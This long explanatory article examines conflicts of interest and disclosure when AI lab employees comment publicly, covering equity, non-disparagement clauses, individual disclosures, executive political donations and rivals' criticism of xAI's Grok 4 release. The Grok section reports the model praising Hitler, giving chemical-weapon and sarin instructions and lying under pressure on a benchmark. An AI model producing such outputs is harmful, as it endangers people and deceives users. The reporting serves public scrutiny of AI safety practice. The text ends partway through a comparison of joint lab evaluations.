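# Conflicts of interest and disclosure when AI lab employees comment in public

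## What conflicts of interest do AI lab employees have?

AI labs are companies that develop the most capable AI models, called frontier models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their employees often comment in public on what the technology can do and how dangerous it may become, in research papers, in interviews and on social media. Few outsiders know as much. But these employees are also paid by the companies they discuss, often own part of them, and work under contracts that limit what they may reveal.

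A conflict of interest is a situation in which a personal stake could bias what someone says or decides, whether or not it does. A researcher who owns shares in Anthropic and calls its newest model safe has a conflict of interest, even if the model is safe and the researcher would have said so without owning shares.

Having a conflict of interest also doesn't mean that someone is lying. Unlike a dishonest speaker, a biased one believes what they say, but they may have stopped checking once they got a result they liked, or decided to put off posting. Because people mostly don't notice this kind of bias in themselves, an employee's assurance that they never think about money is weak evidence that they are unbiased, even if it accurately describes their conscious thoughts.

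The usual remedy is disclosure, which means telling the audience about a stake that bears on a statement, as medical journals require authors to do. Many lab employees also say they are speaking in a personal capacity. This makes clear that the opinion is their own and not their employer's, but it does not change their stake.

### Equity

The largest sums are usually in equity, meaning shares in the employer or rights that can become shares. An option lets an employee buy a share later at a price set in advance, so it gains value as the share price rises. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they meet certain conditions, typically staying for a given time. Equity "vests" as the employee earns it, commonly in instalments over about four years. Employees who leave usually keep the vested part and lose the rest.

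Vested equity in a private company is still hard to spend, because it has no open market. Employees mostly wait for the company to arrange a sale. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it bought back nearly $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. (A valuation is the price of the whole company that the price of one share implies.)

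OpenAI is still private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would not list on a stock exchange in 2026 (The Information, *OpenAI’s Next Round*). In early November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) put the company's value at $1.25 trillion. A month later, OpenAI had extended a $20 billion funding round at that valuation but had not yet closed it (Pritchard, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*). So $1.25 trillion is best read as an asking price that some investors have reportedly met.

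Anthropic has gone further and held an initial public offering (IPO), selling shares to the general public and listing them on an exchange. Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share, with trading from 19 November 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the valuation at that price at about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave a lower figure of $1.3 trillion, even though the share price had risen to $97. The two figures must be based on different share counts, as analysts often disagree about whether to include options and unvested units.

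An IPO does not let employees sell all their shares at once. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that insiders still had billions of shares under lock-up, a period after an offering when they may not sell. If anything, the conflict is sharper during a lock-up than before it, because employees can see the daily price of shares they cannot yet sell. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the second day at $88.30.

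Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) shows how such a figure is calculated. Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before an offering, lists about 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. Multiplying the total by $83 a share gives $232.5 billion, or an average of $43.9 million per employee.

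That average probably doesn't match any one employee's holdings. Anthropic published no breakdown by person, and early employees may hold most of the pool while recent hires hold very little. The stock units had not vested, and holders of options would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise them, plus tax. But the total leaves out shares that employees already own outright. Even an employee with a tenth of the average would have a stake of more than $4 million in the company.

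Employees of one lab can also have a financial interest in another. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, according to Bloomberg figures that Dina relayed, and both Google and Microsoft bought more shares alongside the IPO. A Google DeepMind researcher with shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, therefore has a small interest in a rival's success. A researcher who has moved from one lab to another may hold equity in both.

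### Jobs, colleagues and contracts

A lab employee who angers their employer risks losing their salary and their access to unreleased models and computing power that universities cannot match. Only a few companies do this work, so a reputation for embarrassing one of them could also make it harder to get hired at another.

The most sought-after researchers are in a stronger position. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, favourable vesting schedules, and loose rules that let top researchers "trash rivals" and air their opinions on X. These researchers are hard to fire, but they would also lose far more if it happened. Labs' tolerance also has limits. In the same week, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

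Loyalty can also create a conflict of interest, though shareholding records don't show it. Employees' friends are often their colleagues, so criticising the company in public can mean criticising their friends' work. Many also believe in the company's mission. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, said that its staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". They reason that no rival would act as responsibly, according to the summary of his account in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Someone who believes that has a sincere reason to hold back criticism, because they would expect weakening the most careful lab to help the careless ones. For some employees, this may well be a stronger influence than the value of their shares.

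Pledging shares to charity does not entirely remove an employee's stake, because the employee may feel that speaking out would cost the charity money. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a commenter who is apparently an Anthropic employee promised not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. The commenter said they would consider a severe or wilful breach of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on when to slow development or strengthen safeguards, grounds for quitting. The promise is useful to have on record, but outsiders cannot check it until keeping it would mean giving up pay or donations.

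Then there are legal obligations. In a confidentiality agreement, an employee promises not to reveal specified information that is not public. In a non-disparagement clause, they promise not to criticise the company, even with true statements based on public information. Two invented sentences show the difference:

- "Our next model finished training on Tuesday and did twice as well as the last one on our internal coding test." A confidentiality agreement would forbid this. A non-disparagement clause would allow it, since it contains no criticism.
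- "The company promised to publish its safety tests before releasing the model, published them a month late, and was reckless to do so." A non-disparagement clause would forbid this. A confidentiality agreement would allow it, since anyone can look up the dates.

Confidentiality agreements keep some information from the public, sometimes for good reason, as with security measures. Non-disparagement agreements bias what the public does hear, because employees can praise the lab but not criticize it. The public then can't tell whether an employee who voices no complaints is satisfied or barred from complaining.

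### A worked example

To compare the size of the stakes, take an invented example in which an employee holds $4 million in vested equity and $2 million in unvested equity, and is considering publishing a post that criticises the employer's safety testing. The employee guesses that the post has a 5% chance of lowering the company's value by 1%, and a 2% chance of leading to the loss of both the job and the unvested equity. The expected loss from each outcome is its probability multiplied by the amount lost.

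| What could happen | Chance | Cost if it does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vested equity falls by 1% | 5% | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| The employee loses the job and the unvested equity | 2% | $2,000,000 | $40,000 |

The risk of losing the job matters twenty times as much as the risk to the share price. Applying the 1% fall to the unvested equity as well would add only $1,000, and counting lost salary would widen the gap. The two rows would be equal if the chance of losing the job were one in a thousand, or if the possible fall in the company's value were 20%. One post also probably couldn't move the price noticeably. Anthropic's shares fell about 9% between the first day's close and the second's, a loss of roughly $360,000 on a $4 million holding.

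An employee who tells readers only that they own shares in the company leaves out their larger stake, which is what they stand to lose by annoying their managers.

The expected loss depends on who is speaking. A founder with $4 billion in vested shares and no realistic prospect of dismissal faces an expected loss of $2 million from the same 5% chance of a 1% fall, and almost nothing from the other row. If the employer can also take back vested equity, as OpenAI threatened in its exit terms until 2024, the 2% chance applies to all $6 million and the expected loss on that row triples to $120,000. An IPO gradually weakens the threat of dismissal, because staff need the job less as their equity vests and lock-ups end. Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether newly rich staff would leave. They might also stay and speak more freely.

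### Which way does the bias run?

If everyone knew which way the stakes pushed, readers could simply correct for them. With AI lab employees this is hard.

One pressure is to play risks down, because customers prefer products that sound safe and investors prefer businesses that sound normal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, accuses Anthropic of doing this. He argues that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats controlling its models as a routine problem, and understates its willingness to pay for safety.

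*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the same document as perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever from a company going public. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share the concern. The two readings are more compatible than they seem, because the language is startling for a prospectus but mild compared with the public estimate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The prospectus reveals little about anyone's motives, since US securities rules require companies to tell investors about material risks, and a company that has listed a danger is harder to sue for hiding it.

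Lab employees also face the opposite pressure, to play up risks. Saying that a technology could end the world implies that it is very powerful, which appeals to investors. Warnings also build support for regulation, and a company worth a trillion dollars can afford expensive mandatory testing more easily than a small competitor can. A common objection to anything lab employees say about danger is therefore that their warnings are a form of advertising.

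Warnings about AI risk can serve a lab's commercial interests. Concern about safety has commercial value in hiring. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives in AI must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. A warning about future AI can also be compatible with promoting current products. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend), backed Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that the risk from current models was low. That may be exactly what he believes, but it also avoids harming Anthropic's current product.

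But the hype objection is harder to apply to warnings that cost the speaker money. Coxon quit about ten weeks before the shares began trading, and under ordinary terms he would have lost any unvested equity. Hubinger stayed, but he made a public statement that is hard to see as advertising. While his employer was preparing to sell shares, he said that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one.

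It is less clear whether safety warnings help or hurt companies financially. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company had reason to tell them this, because in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Although this was a refusal rather than a warning, it shows that positions of this kind can lose a company customers.

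It is much less clear whether the warnings themselves hurt the share sale. The $1.5 trillion valuation was below the $2 trillion expected earlier, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144% to 47%, a more obvious reason for investors to pay less.

The objection that warnings are hype is therefore strongest against executives who speak in general terms about a future danger from the whole industry's products, and weakest against an employee who names a specific failing of their own employer. Even then, a warning that goes against the speaker's interests is evidence that they mean it, not that they are right. A danger can also be real when warning about it is good for business.

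## What do employees disclose when they comment in public?

Most lab employees who comment in public disclose their employer's name and little else, usually in a social media profile rather than in the post. Some add that their views are their own. A few mention that they own equity, but hardly anyone gives an amount. Nobody appears to have counted how often employees make each of these disclosures, so the evidence consists of examples, and the best-documented ones come from people who are unusually open.

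| What the employee states | What readers learn | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's name, in a profile | Who pays the speaker | Whether the speaker owns equity |
| "Views my own" | The company did not issue the statement | Whether the company read it first |
| "In a personal capacity" | The speaker acted alone, for example in signing a letter or making a donation | Whether the speaker's job is the reason anyone is paying attention |
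| "I hold equity" | The speaker gains if the company does well | How much they hold, and whether they have promised to give it away |

The employer's name is the most useful of these for its length. When a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic criticises xAI, a reader who checks the profile learns that the critic works for a competitor. But when people share the post as a screenshot or journalists quote it in an article, the profile is often missing, and readers may see an expert's opinion without learning who employs the expert.

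The disclaimer "views my own" mostly protects the company from having to answer for the opinions of thousands of staff. It can mislead a little if readers take "my own" to mean "independent". Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, gave a more informative disclaimer in an interview about when an AI company should stop development. He said that he was not speaking for Anthropic and would not try to be consistent with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Listeners therefore knew that his answer might contradict his employer's written rules, which they would not have learned from "views my own".

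### Joe Carlsmith's equity

Joe Carlsmith made one of the fullest disclosures by any lab employee in a long public post explaining his move to Anthropic. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying risks from advanced AI. He left in late 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude, including the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

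Carlsmith wrote that he already owned shares in companies whose value depends on AI, and that equity in Anthropic could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave, or to see the equity lose value. He also disclosed that the communications teams of both organisations had seen the post before he published it.

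He was worried that people would read his joining as an endorsement, so he set out where he disagreed with the company. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thought that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to try.

A reader asked why, given all this, he was comfortable taking any equity. Someone who evaluates a model's character may conclude that the company should not train it further or release it. The reader thought that, as a basic precaution, reaching that conclusion should not cost such a person a fortune.

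The objection is stronger against an evaluator than against most employees, because an evaluator has more influence over the company's value. The invented employee with $4 million in vested equity faced an expected loss of $2,000 on those shares from writing a critical post. Suppose that they evaluate models, that a bad finding has a 50% chance of delaying a release, and that a delay would lower the shares' value by 5%. Reporting the finding, as their job requires, would then carry an expected loss of $100,000, fifty times as much.

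Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real and described two ways it could do harm. Equity might bias his judgement about whether a model was safe. Even if his judgement stayed sound, equity might also give him an interest that differs from everyone else's, since a decision that is good for the world, such as dropping out of the race to build advanced AI, could be very bad for shareholders. Disclosure helps somewhat with the first problem, because readers can discount what he says, but it does little about the second, which concerns what he does inside the company.

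He took the equity anyway, partly because of how much he could donate. He also listed security, freedom in choosing later work, money for his own projects, and help for his family and perhaps children, and he said outright that he gave weight to non-altruistic reasons. Such admissions are rare in public statements of this kind, and this one makes the rest of his account easier to believe.

Carlsmith was less sure what the general rule should be. Labs could pay everyone in cash, or only the safety staff, while keeping total pay the same. If neither happens, safety staff could refuse equity and accept much lower pay, but that would make safety work less attractive to good researchers who also care about money. He also noted that employees who refuse equity still have a salary, and may keep quiet to protect it.

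He planned to accept the equity for now, keep thinking, and give it up if he later decided he should. This plan is weak because the person with the conflict decides when it has become too serious. If equity can bias his judgement about Claude, it can also bias his decision about whether to keep it. A condition fixed in advance, such as selling before taking part in any decision about a release, would have been easier for outsiders to check.

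The post also gave no amounts. A reader asked what the old and new jobs paid, or at least the ratio between them. Others in the discussion tried to work it out, and one estimated that Anthropic offered mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. The question matters more now that Anthropic has gone public.

### Does pledging equity to charity help?

An Anthropic employee who held equity joined the discussion and defended keeping it. The employee had pledged half of it to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. They conceded that the pledge still biased them, but argued that the effect was small because many colleagues planned to give to similar causes and together held vastly more equity. Someone who cares about those causes would therefore have about 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed even without their own shares.

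The arithmetic is sound. Suppose like-minded colleagues intend to give away $10 billion in shares and the employee has pledged $2 million. If the share price falls by 10%, the causes lose $1 billion from the colleagues and $200,000 from the employee, which adds only 0.02% to the loss.

But this is only an argument that giving up equity wouldn't remove the conflict, which could still be large. If the employee values a colleague's donation as much as their own, their stake in Anthropic's success is the $10 billion. Readers who hoped that a charitable pledge made an employee neutral have reason to be more worried.

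Donation matching adds to this. Another participant, who had helped colleagues plan their giving, said that Anthropic matches donations three to one for relatively early employees, on up to half of their equity, and one to one for later employees, on up to a quarter. An early employee with $4 million who pledges half would keep $2 million and send $8 million to charity, counting the match. If the company pays the match in shares, the amount that the employee cares about and that depends on the share price rises from $4 million to $10 million.

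The employee also said they had never noticed their equity influencing them when they argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. This is weak evidence, as any such assurance is. They added that if money motivated them, they would put far more effort into reducing their taxes. That is better evidence because it concerns what they do, but plenty of people neglect their taxes and still dislike losing money.

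The employee's best point was that social surroundings distort judgement far more than equity does. They guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco has ten times the effect of equity. They said their own biases came from having a secure, high-status job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings, and enjoying being an insider. Equity plausibly matters less than social surroundings for most employees, since one person's remarks rarely affect a company's value, but this is less plausible for someone whose findings could delay a product.

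One participant in the discussion suggested that equity might make a warning more convincing, because the speaker would be warning against their own interest. They thought this would matter mainly inside the company, where the speaker can tell colleagues that everyone's shares are at risk. Outsiders often assume that warnings of extinction are good for business, so they may trust a speaker with equity less. An employee who mainly writes for the public therefore has more to gain from giving up their equity.

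### How much should people disclose?

If social ties matter more than equity, it seems employees should disclose their social ties too. People argued about this in response to a 2024 essay by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. Ngo described the AI safety movement as seeking power and urged people working in it to be more cooperative. One commenter thought that Ngo believed what he wrote, but that OpenAI would probably benefit if the movement had less influence. The commenter said that someone at a tobacco company can have good advice for people worried about smoking, but should mention where they work.

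Ngo added a disclaimer, agreeing that employees may consciously or unconsciously hold back ideas that could get them into trouble, and that readers should know this. But he rejected two of the commenter's other grounds for disclosure, that Ngo had many friends and colleagues at OpenAI and that people whose beliefs suit a lab are the ones who stay there. He said both facts are somewhat informative, but so is having worked only at nonprofits, and once people start disclosing such things "there's no clear stopping point". He wanted to limit disclosure to "current relevant conflicts of interest".

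Others thought Ngo should disclose more in this case. One pointed out that OpenAI was trying to gain far more power than an ordinary company, and that some of the behaviour Ngo criticised was meant to stop that. Another worried about disclaimers piling up and didn't want a permanent rule, but thought a longer disclaimer could still be good to volunteer.

Ngo is right that a disclosure rule needs a limit, and mostly right about friends. Nearly everyone at OpenAI has friends there, so readers who know the employer learn almost nothing new from a sentence about friends. The same test favours disclosing things readers could not guess, such as an unusually large holding, a decision to refuse equity, or a review by the communications team before publication.

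The word "current" is harder to apply, as Karnofsky's case shows. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic and a former OpenAI employee, and has stated that he has "a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI via my spouse". The OpenAI stake comes from a job his wife left years ago, so a disclosure statement would leave it out if "current" means the present employer, but would include it if "current" means money that someone could gain or lose today. The second reading is better, and it would also cover researchers who move between labs and keep their old shares. Medical journals go further and usually ask authors about ties from recent years.

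Karnofsky's short statement covers both his marriage and the related financial interest. But he made it in only one place, so people who discuss him elsewhere may not see it. On one forum, another user had to supply it as context.

The journalist Casey Newton has handled this problem better than most lab employees. His partner became a software engineer at Anthropic in January 2025. The *Ethics policy* of Platformer, Newton's newsletter, states that his partner found the job independently, will not be a source and will not pass on confidential information. The couple live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate. Newton updated the page in February 2026, when they became engaged. He owns no individual stocks, though his retirement accounts hold a range of them.

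Newton puts the details on that page. He also puts a short notice, with a link, at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry, even if the column never mentions Anthropic. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* opens with "This is a column about AI. My boyfriend works at Anthropic." The story is unflattering to OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, so a reader might reasonably want to know about the connection and could not have guessed it.

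Even this policy does not mention whether Newton's partner holds equity in Anthropic, which may now be worth far more than a salary. Separate finances will also mean less after a wedding. Still, readers of Newton's column learn more about his indirect stake than readers of a typical lab employee's post do about a direct one. The difference is partly fair, because the employee's profile already names the lab. But employees could easily follow Newton's example by linking from their profile to a page disclosing their interests.

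### What do company rules say about staff posts?

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published their social media rules for staff. Curi describes the policies at leading labs as "largely freewheeling", which fits how bluntly their researchers argue online. But outsiders can't infer the written rules from a lack of enforcement.

Carlsmith's post describes the terms for his public writing, which employees rarely disclose. Before he started at Anthropic, he and the company agreed that he would get its approval for public writing about his work there, such as the design of Claude's character. He could write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He would also keep the communications team informally updated about planned writing on AI.

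These terms are fairly generous, and Carlsmith said that he would see it as a strong reason to leave if they didn't work in practice. They also affect how to read his disclaimers, since "speaking only for myself" is a condition his employer set as well as a courtesy to readers. He needs approval on the subject where he has the most inside knowledge. Carlsmith spent some time settling these expectations, and a less well-known recruit may have had less room to negotiate.

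OpenAI has made one part of its rules public in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which states that employees may donate to and advise candidates and political groups in their personal capacities, and that they speak for themselves when they do. The limits on other kinds of speech are less clear. After OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that everyone at OpenAI was now "left guessing where the line is".

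Unpublished rules are a problem for readers as well as staff. Readers who don't know which posts need approval can't tell whether the company checked a post marked "views my own" or never saw it. Publishing the rules would easily fix this, and employees wouldn't have to add anything to their posts.

### Can an executive speak in a personal capacity?

The personal-capacity label works fairly well for junior researchers, because few people would mistake their opinions for company policy. The political donations of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, show that it works much less well for executives.

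In 2025 Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump, and $25 million to Leading the Future, which promotes AI, according to Gizmodo. Both are super PACs, US political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). One of its targets, the New York state assembly member Alex Bores, lost a congressional primary.

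Brockman said he gave the money in a personal capacity. On 1 June 2026 OpenAI said that it had made no donations to super PACs, did not direct Leading the Future and could not see into its operations. It added that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

There is no sign that any of this was false. If the label means only that the company neither paid nor gave orders, it was accurate. But people who hear that a company's president has spent $25 million on elections want to know what the company's leaders are trying to achieve, and the label doesn't help with that. Brockman helps decide what OpenAI wants, and the candidates his money was spent against wanted to regulate the company. His own explanation also made his views harder to separate from OpenAI's. He told WIRED that what mattered most was getting the technology right and "making that benefit everyone", which is close to OpenAI's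 official mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

Some of OpenAI's own staff did not accept the separation, although they knew the company far better than the public did. They criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC* (Stan, 2026). About ten days after OpenAI's statement, Brockman told employees on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and that he had no plans to give more. Leading the Future had said that the couple would give $50 million in total.

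It is less certain why Brockman stopped. He called the super PAC a distraction for staff. Lovely (2026) drew on internal Slack messages and credited the employees in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited both employees and pressure from outside the company. It had an interest in claiming a victory, but the timing and Brockman's own message suggest that staff objections mattered.

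OpenAI's rule allowing personal donations also protected Brockman's critics. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, which opposes the group Brockman funded. A ban on personal donations would have prevented both donations. But the employees did not have equal influence, since Brockman's gift was roughly 125 times the size of theirs.

OpenAI could also point out that its positions later moved away from the super PAC's. Yildirim noted that by September the company was backing two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits of AI labs. But researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push the company away from resisting regulation. If so, the president's personal politics were closer to the company's when he donated than when the company was distancing itself from the donation.

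Anthropic's prospectus lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to the business, according to Nolan. If damage to his reputation can hurt shareholders, a remark he presents as personal can hurt them too. A claim to be speaking personally deserves less weight the closer the speaker is to the company's decisions.

Executives could make up for this by disclosing more than their staff do, but Brockman told only OpenAI's employees that he had changed his mind. He told them in June, and *The New York Times* reported it on 30 September. Until then, voters could check campaign-finance filings to see whether a second $25 million had arrived, but they couldn't tell whether he still intended to send it.

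## How do employees speak about rival companies?

Lab employees have much less to lose from criticising a rival than from criticising their own employer. For the invented employee considering a critical post, nearly all of the expected loss came from the risk of dismissal. Making the same complaint about a competitor carries almost no such risk, and colleagues may enjoy it. So employees are likely to talk publicly about other labs' failings more than their own lab's, even if they are all honest.

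### Grok 4's missing system card

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. In the same week an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI published no system card for the new model, meaning a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. Other leading labs usually publish one alongside a major release.

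Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to do safety research at OpenAI, wrote that he hadn't wanted to post about Grok's safety because he worked at a competitor, "but it's not about competition". Al-Sibai quotes his posts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Barak called the episode "completely irresponsible" and objected that xAI had released no information about any tests for dangerous capabilities. He said Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and thought it "unclear if any safety training was done". He also criticised Grok's companion mode, which offers AI characters as company, for amplifying emotional dependence.

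Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that xAI had launched Grok 4 without documenting any safety testing. He called this "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major labs.

Barak stated his affiliation in the post itself, so it still appeared when journalists quoted him. His assurance about his motives adds little, as with any such assurance. Marks's quoted posts don't mention that he worked for a competitor, but he conceded more than Barak, writing that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had problems with how they released models, though they "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment". Al-Sibai's paraphrase names only Google and OpenAI, so it didn't tell her readers that Marks had included his own employer.

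Barak praised other companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, for publishing system cards. The quoted posts don't acknowledge that OpenAI had decided earlier that year not to publish one for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that both OpenAI and Google had also released models before publishing system cards for them.

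Still, the rivals were applying a standard that xAI had already accepted. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company committed to publishing its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses, and to being transparent about its risk assessments.

xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had skipped testing. He said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Marks wondered in public which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

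### What xAI did next

On 20 August, six weeks after the release, xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). Its most important results concern biology. On the text-only part of a test of problem-solving in virology laboratories, Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's developer interface and 71% in the web version, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said it had added filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders lacked this information for six weeks while anyone could use the model, and that delay is a stronger argument for system cards than any of the adjectives used about the release in July.

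The card describes the versions of Grok 4 on sale in August, with the safeguards they had by then, so it does not settle whether xAI tested the model properly before release. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, reported that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails at launch. A week after the card came out, the model still answered a direct request for instructions to make the nerve agent sarin, although xAI had reported that it refused almost all harmful requests. The blog also reported that xAI had quietly deleted the name of an outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, while still citing "third-party testing" as evidence that Grok 4's hacking abilities were limited.

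Once xAI had published its rules and results, critics could compare the two instead of relying on inference, whoever employed them. In August the company set a limit that its models should lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 scored 43%. About a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that this was not a serious concern for a coding model.

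xAI kept publishing. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, it stated that it had tested that model's safety before release. In December xAI (2025) issued a new risk framework, written to comply with California's law on AI transparency. It is hard to tell how much the rivals' criticism contributed. xAI had promised an updated safety policy back in February, and regulation gave it other reasons to publish.

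Former employees' comments are a partial check on what outsiders say. In February 2026, two former xAI employees told The Verge that staff had become disillusioned with the company's disregard for safety, and one called safety "a dead org" there. They had seen the company from inside and were not speaking for a competitor, but they were anonymous, so readers can't tell whether they held xAI shares, had a grievance or had taken a job at another lab. Their comments also concern the company's general attitude and don't show which tests it ran on Grok 4 in July 2025. CNN (2026) reported that two co-founders quit within 24 hours of each other that same week, leaving half of the original founders at the company. But people leave a company during a merger for many reasons, so the departures are weak evidence about safety.

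### Facts and judgements

Barak and Marks made several kinds of claim, and their conflict of interest does not affect all of them equally.

| Claim in July 2025 | Could outsiders check it? | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| xAI had published no system card | Yes, by looking for one | True until 20 August |
| Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions | Yes, by asking it | xAI confirmed it and changed the model's instructions |
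| xAI did nothing to assess safety before release | No | Hendrycks denied it; xAI published no results until August |
| The release was "reckless" | Only in part, since it depends on what counts as reckless | Still a matter of opinion |

Readers hardly need to trust the speaker to believe the first claim, because if it had been false, xAI could have embarrassed Barak and Marks by posting a link. People who didn't work at a rival lab made the same observation. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI models, noted on 10 July that Grok 4 had no model card.

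The word "reckless" carries no such risk, because xAI could disagree but couldn't prove Marks wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking each claim is as likely to be true as false. A rival's employee would say that there is no system card 50% of the time if that is true and 1% of the time if it is false, so hearing the claim should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to about 98% (50 ÷ (50 + 1)). The same employee would call a release reckless 60% of the time if it was and 30% of the time if it was merely hasty, so hearing that claim should raise the reader's confidence only to 67%.

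If the speaker were instead someone with no stake, who was less tempted to exaggerate, they would make the false claim about the system card 0.5% of the time and misuse "reckless" 10% of the time. The reader should then be 99% confident of the first claim and 86% confident of the second. In this example, the conflict of interest lowers the reader's confidence by one percentage point on the checkable fact and 19 points on the judgement.

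The claim that xAI did nothing to assess safety is risky for readers because it sounds like a fact, but only people inside xAI could check it. Marks could see that xAI had published nothing, but not whether it had done any safety assessment, so a careful reader would have accepted only the claim about publication.

Even true and checkable claims can mislead when employees choose which ones to publicise. If employees of five labs each publicise only the lapses of the other four, every statement may be accurate. But a lab with many outspoken researchers will look better than one with few, because its staff will publicise more of its rivals' failures.

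Tests by someone with different interests help here. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page in its catalogue of models for business customers, warns that Microsoft's tests found Grok 4 less aligned than other models in the same service and more likely to produce harmful content. Microsoft is not neutral, since it owns part of OpenAI. But it was selling Grok 4 when it published the warning, so it had little reason to exaggerate the model's faults.

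### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic examined each other more formally in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Both published their results that August. To make the tests possible, each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) compares Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four OpenAI models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

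Neither company came out ahead on everything:

- **Conflicting instructions.** Claude did best at following a developer's rules when a user tried to talk it out of them, slightly ahead of o3.
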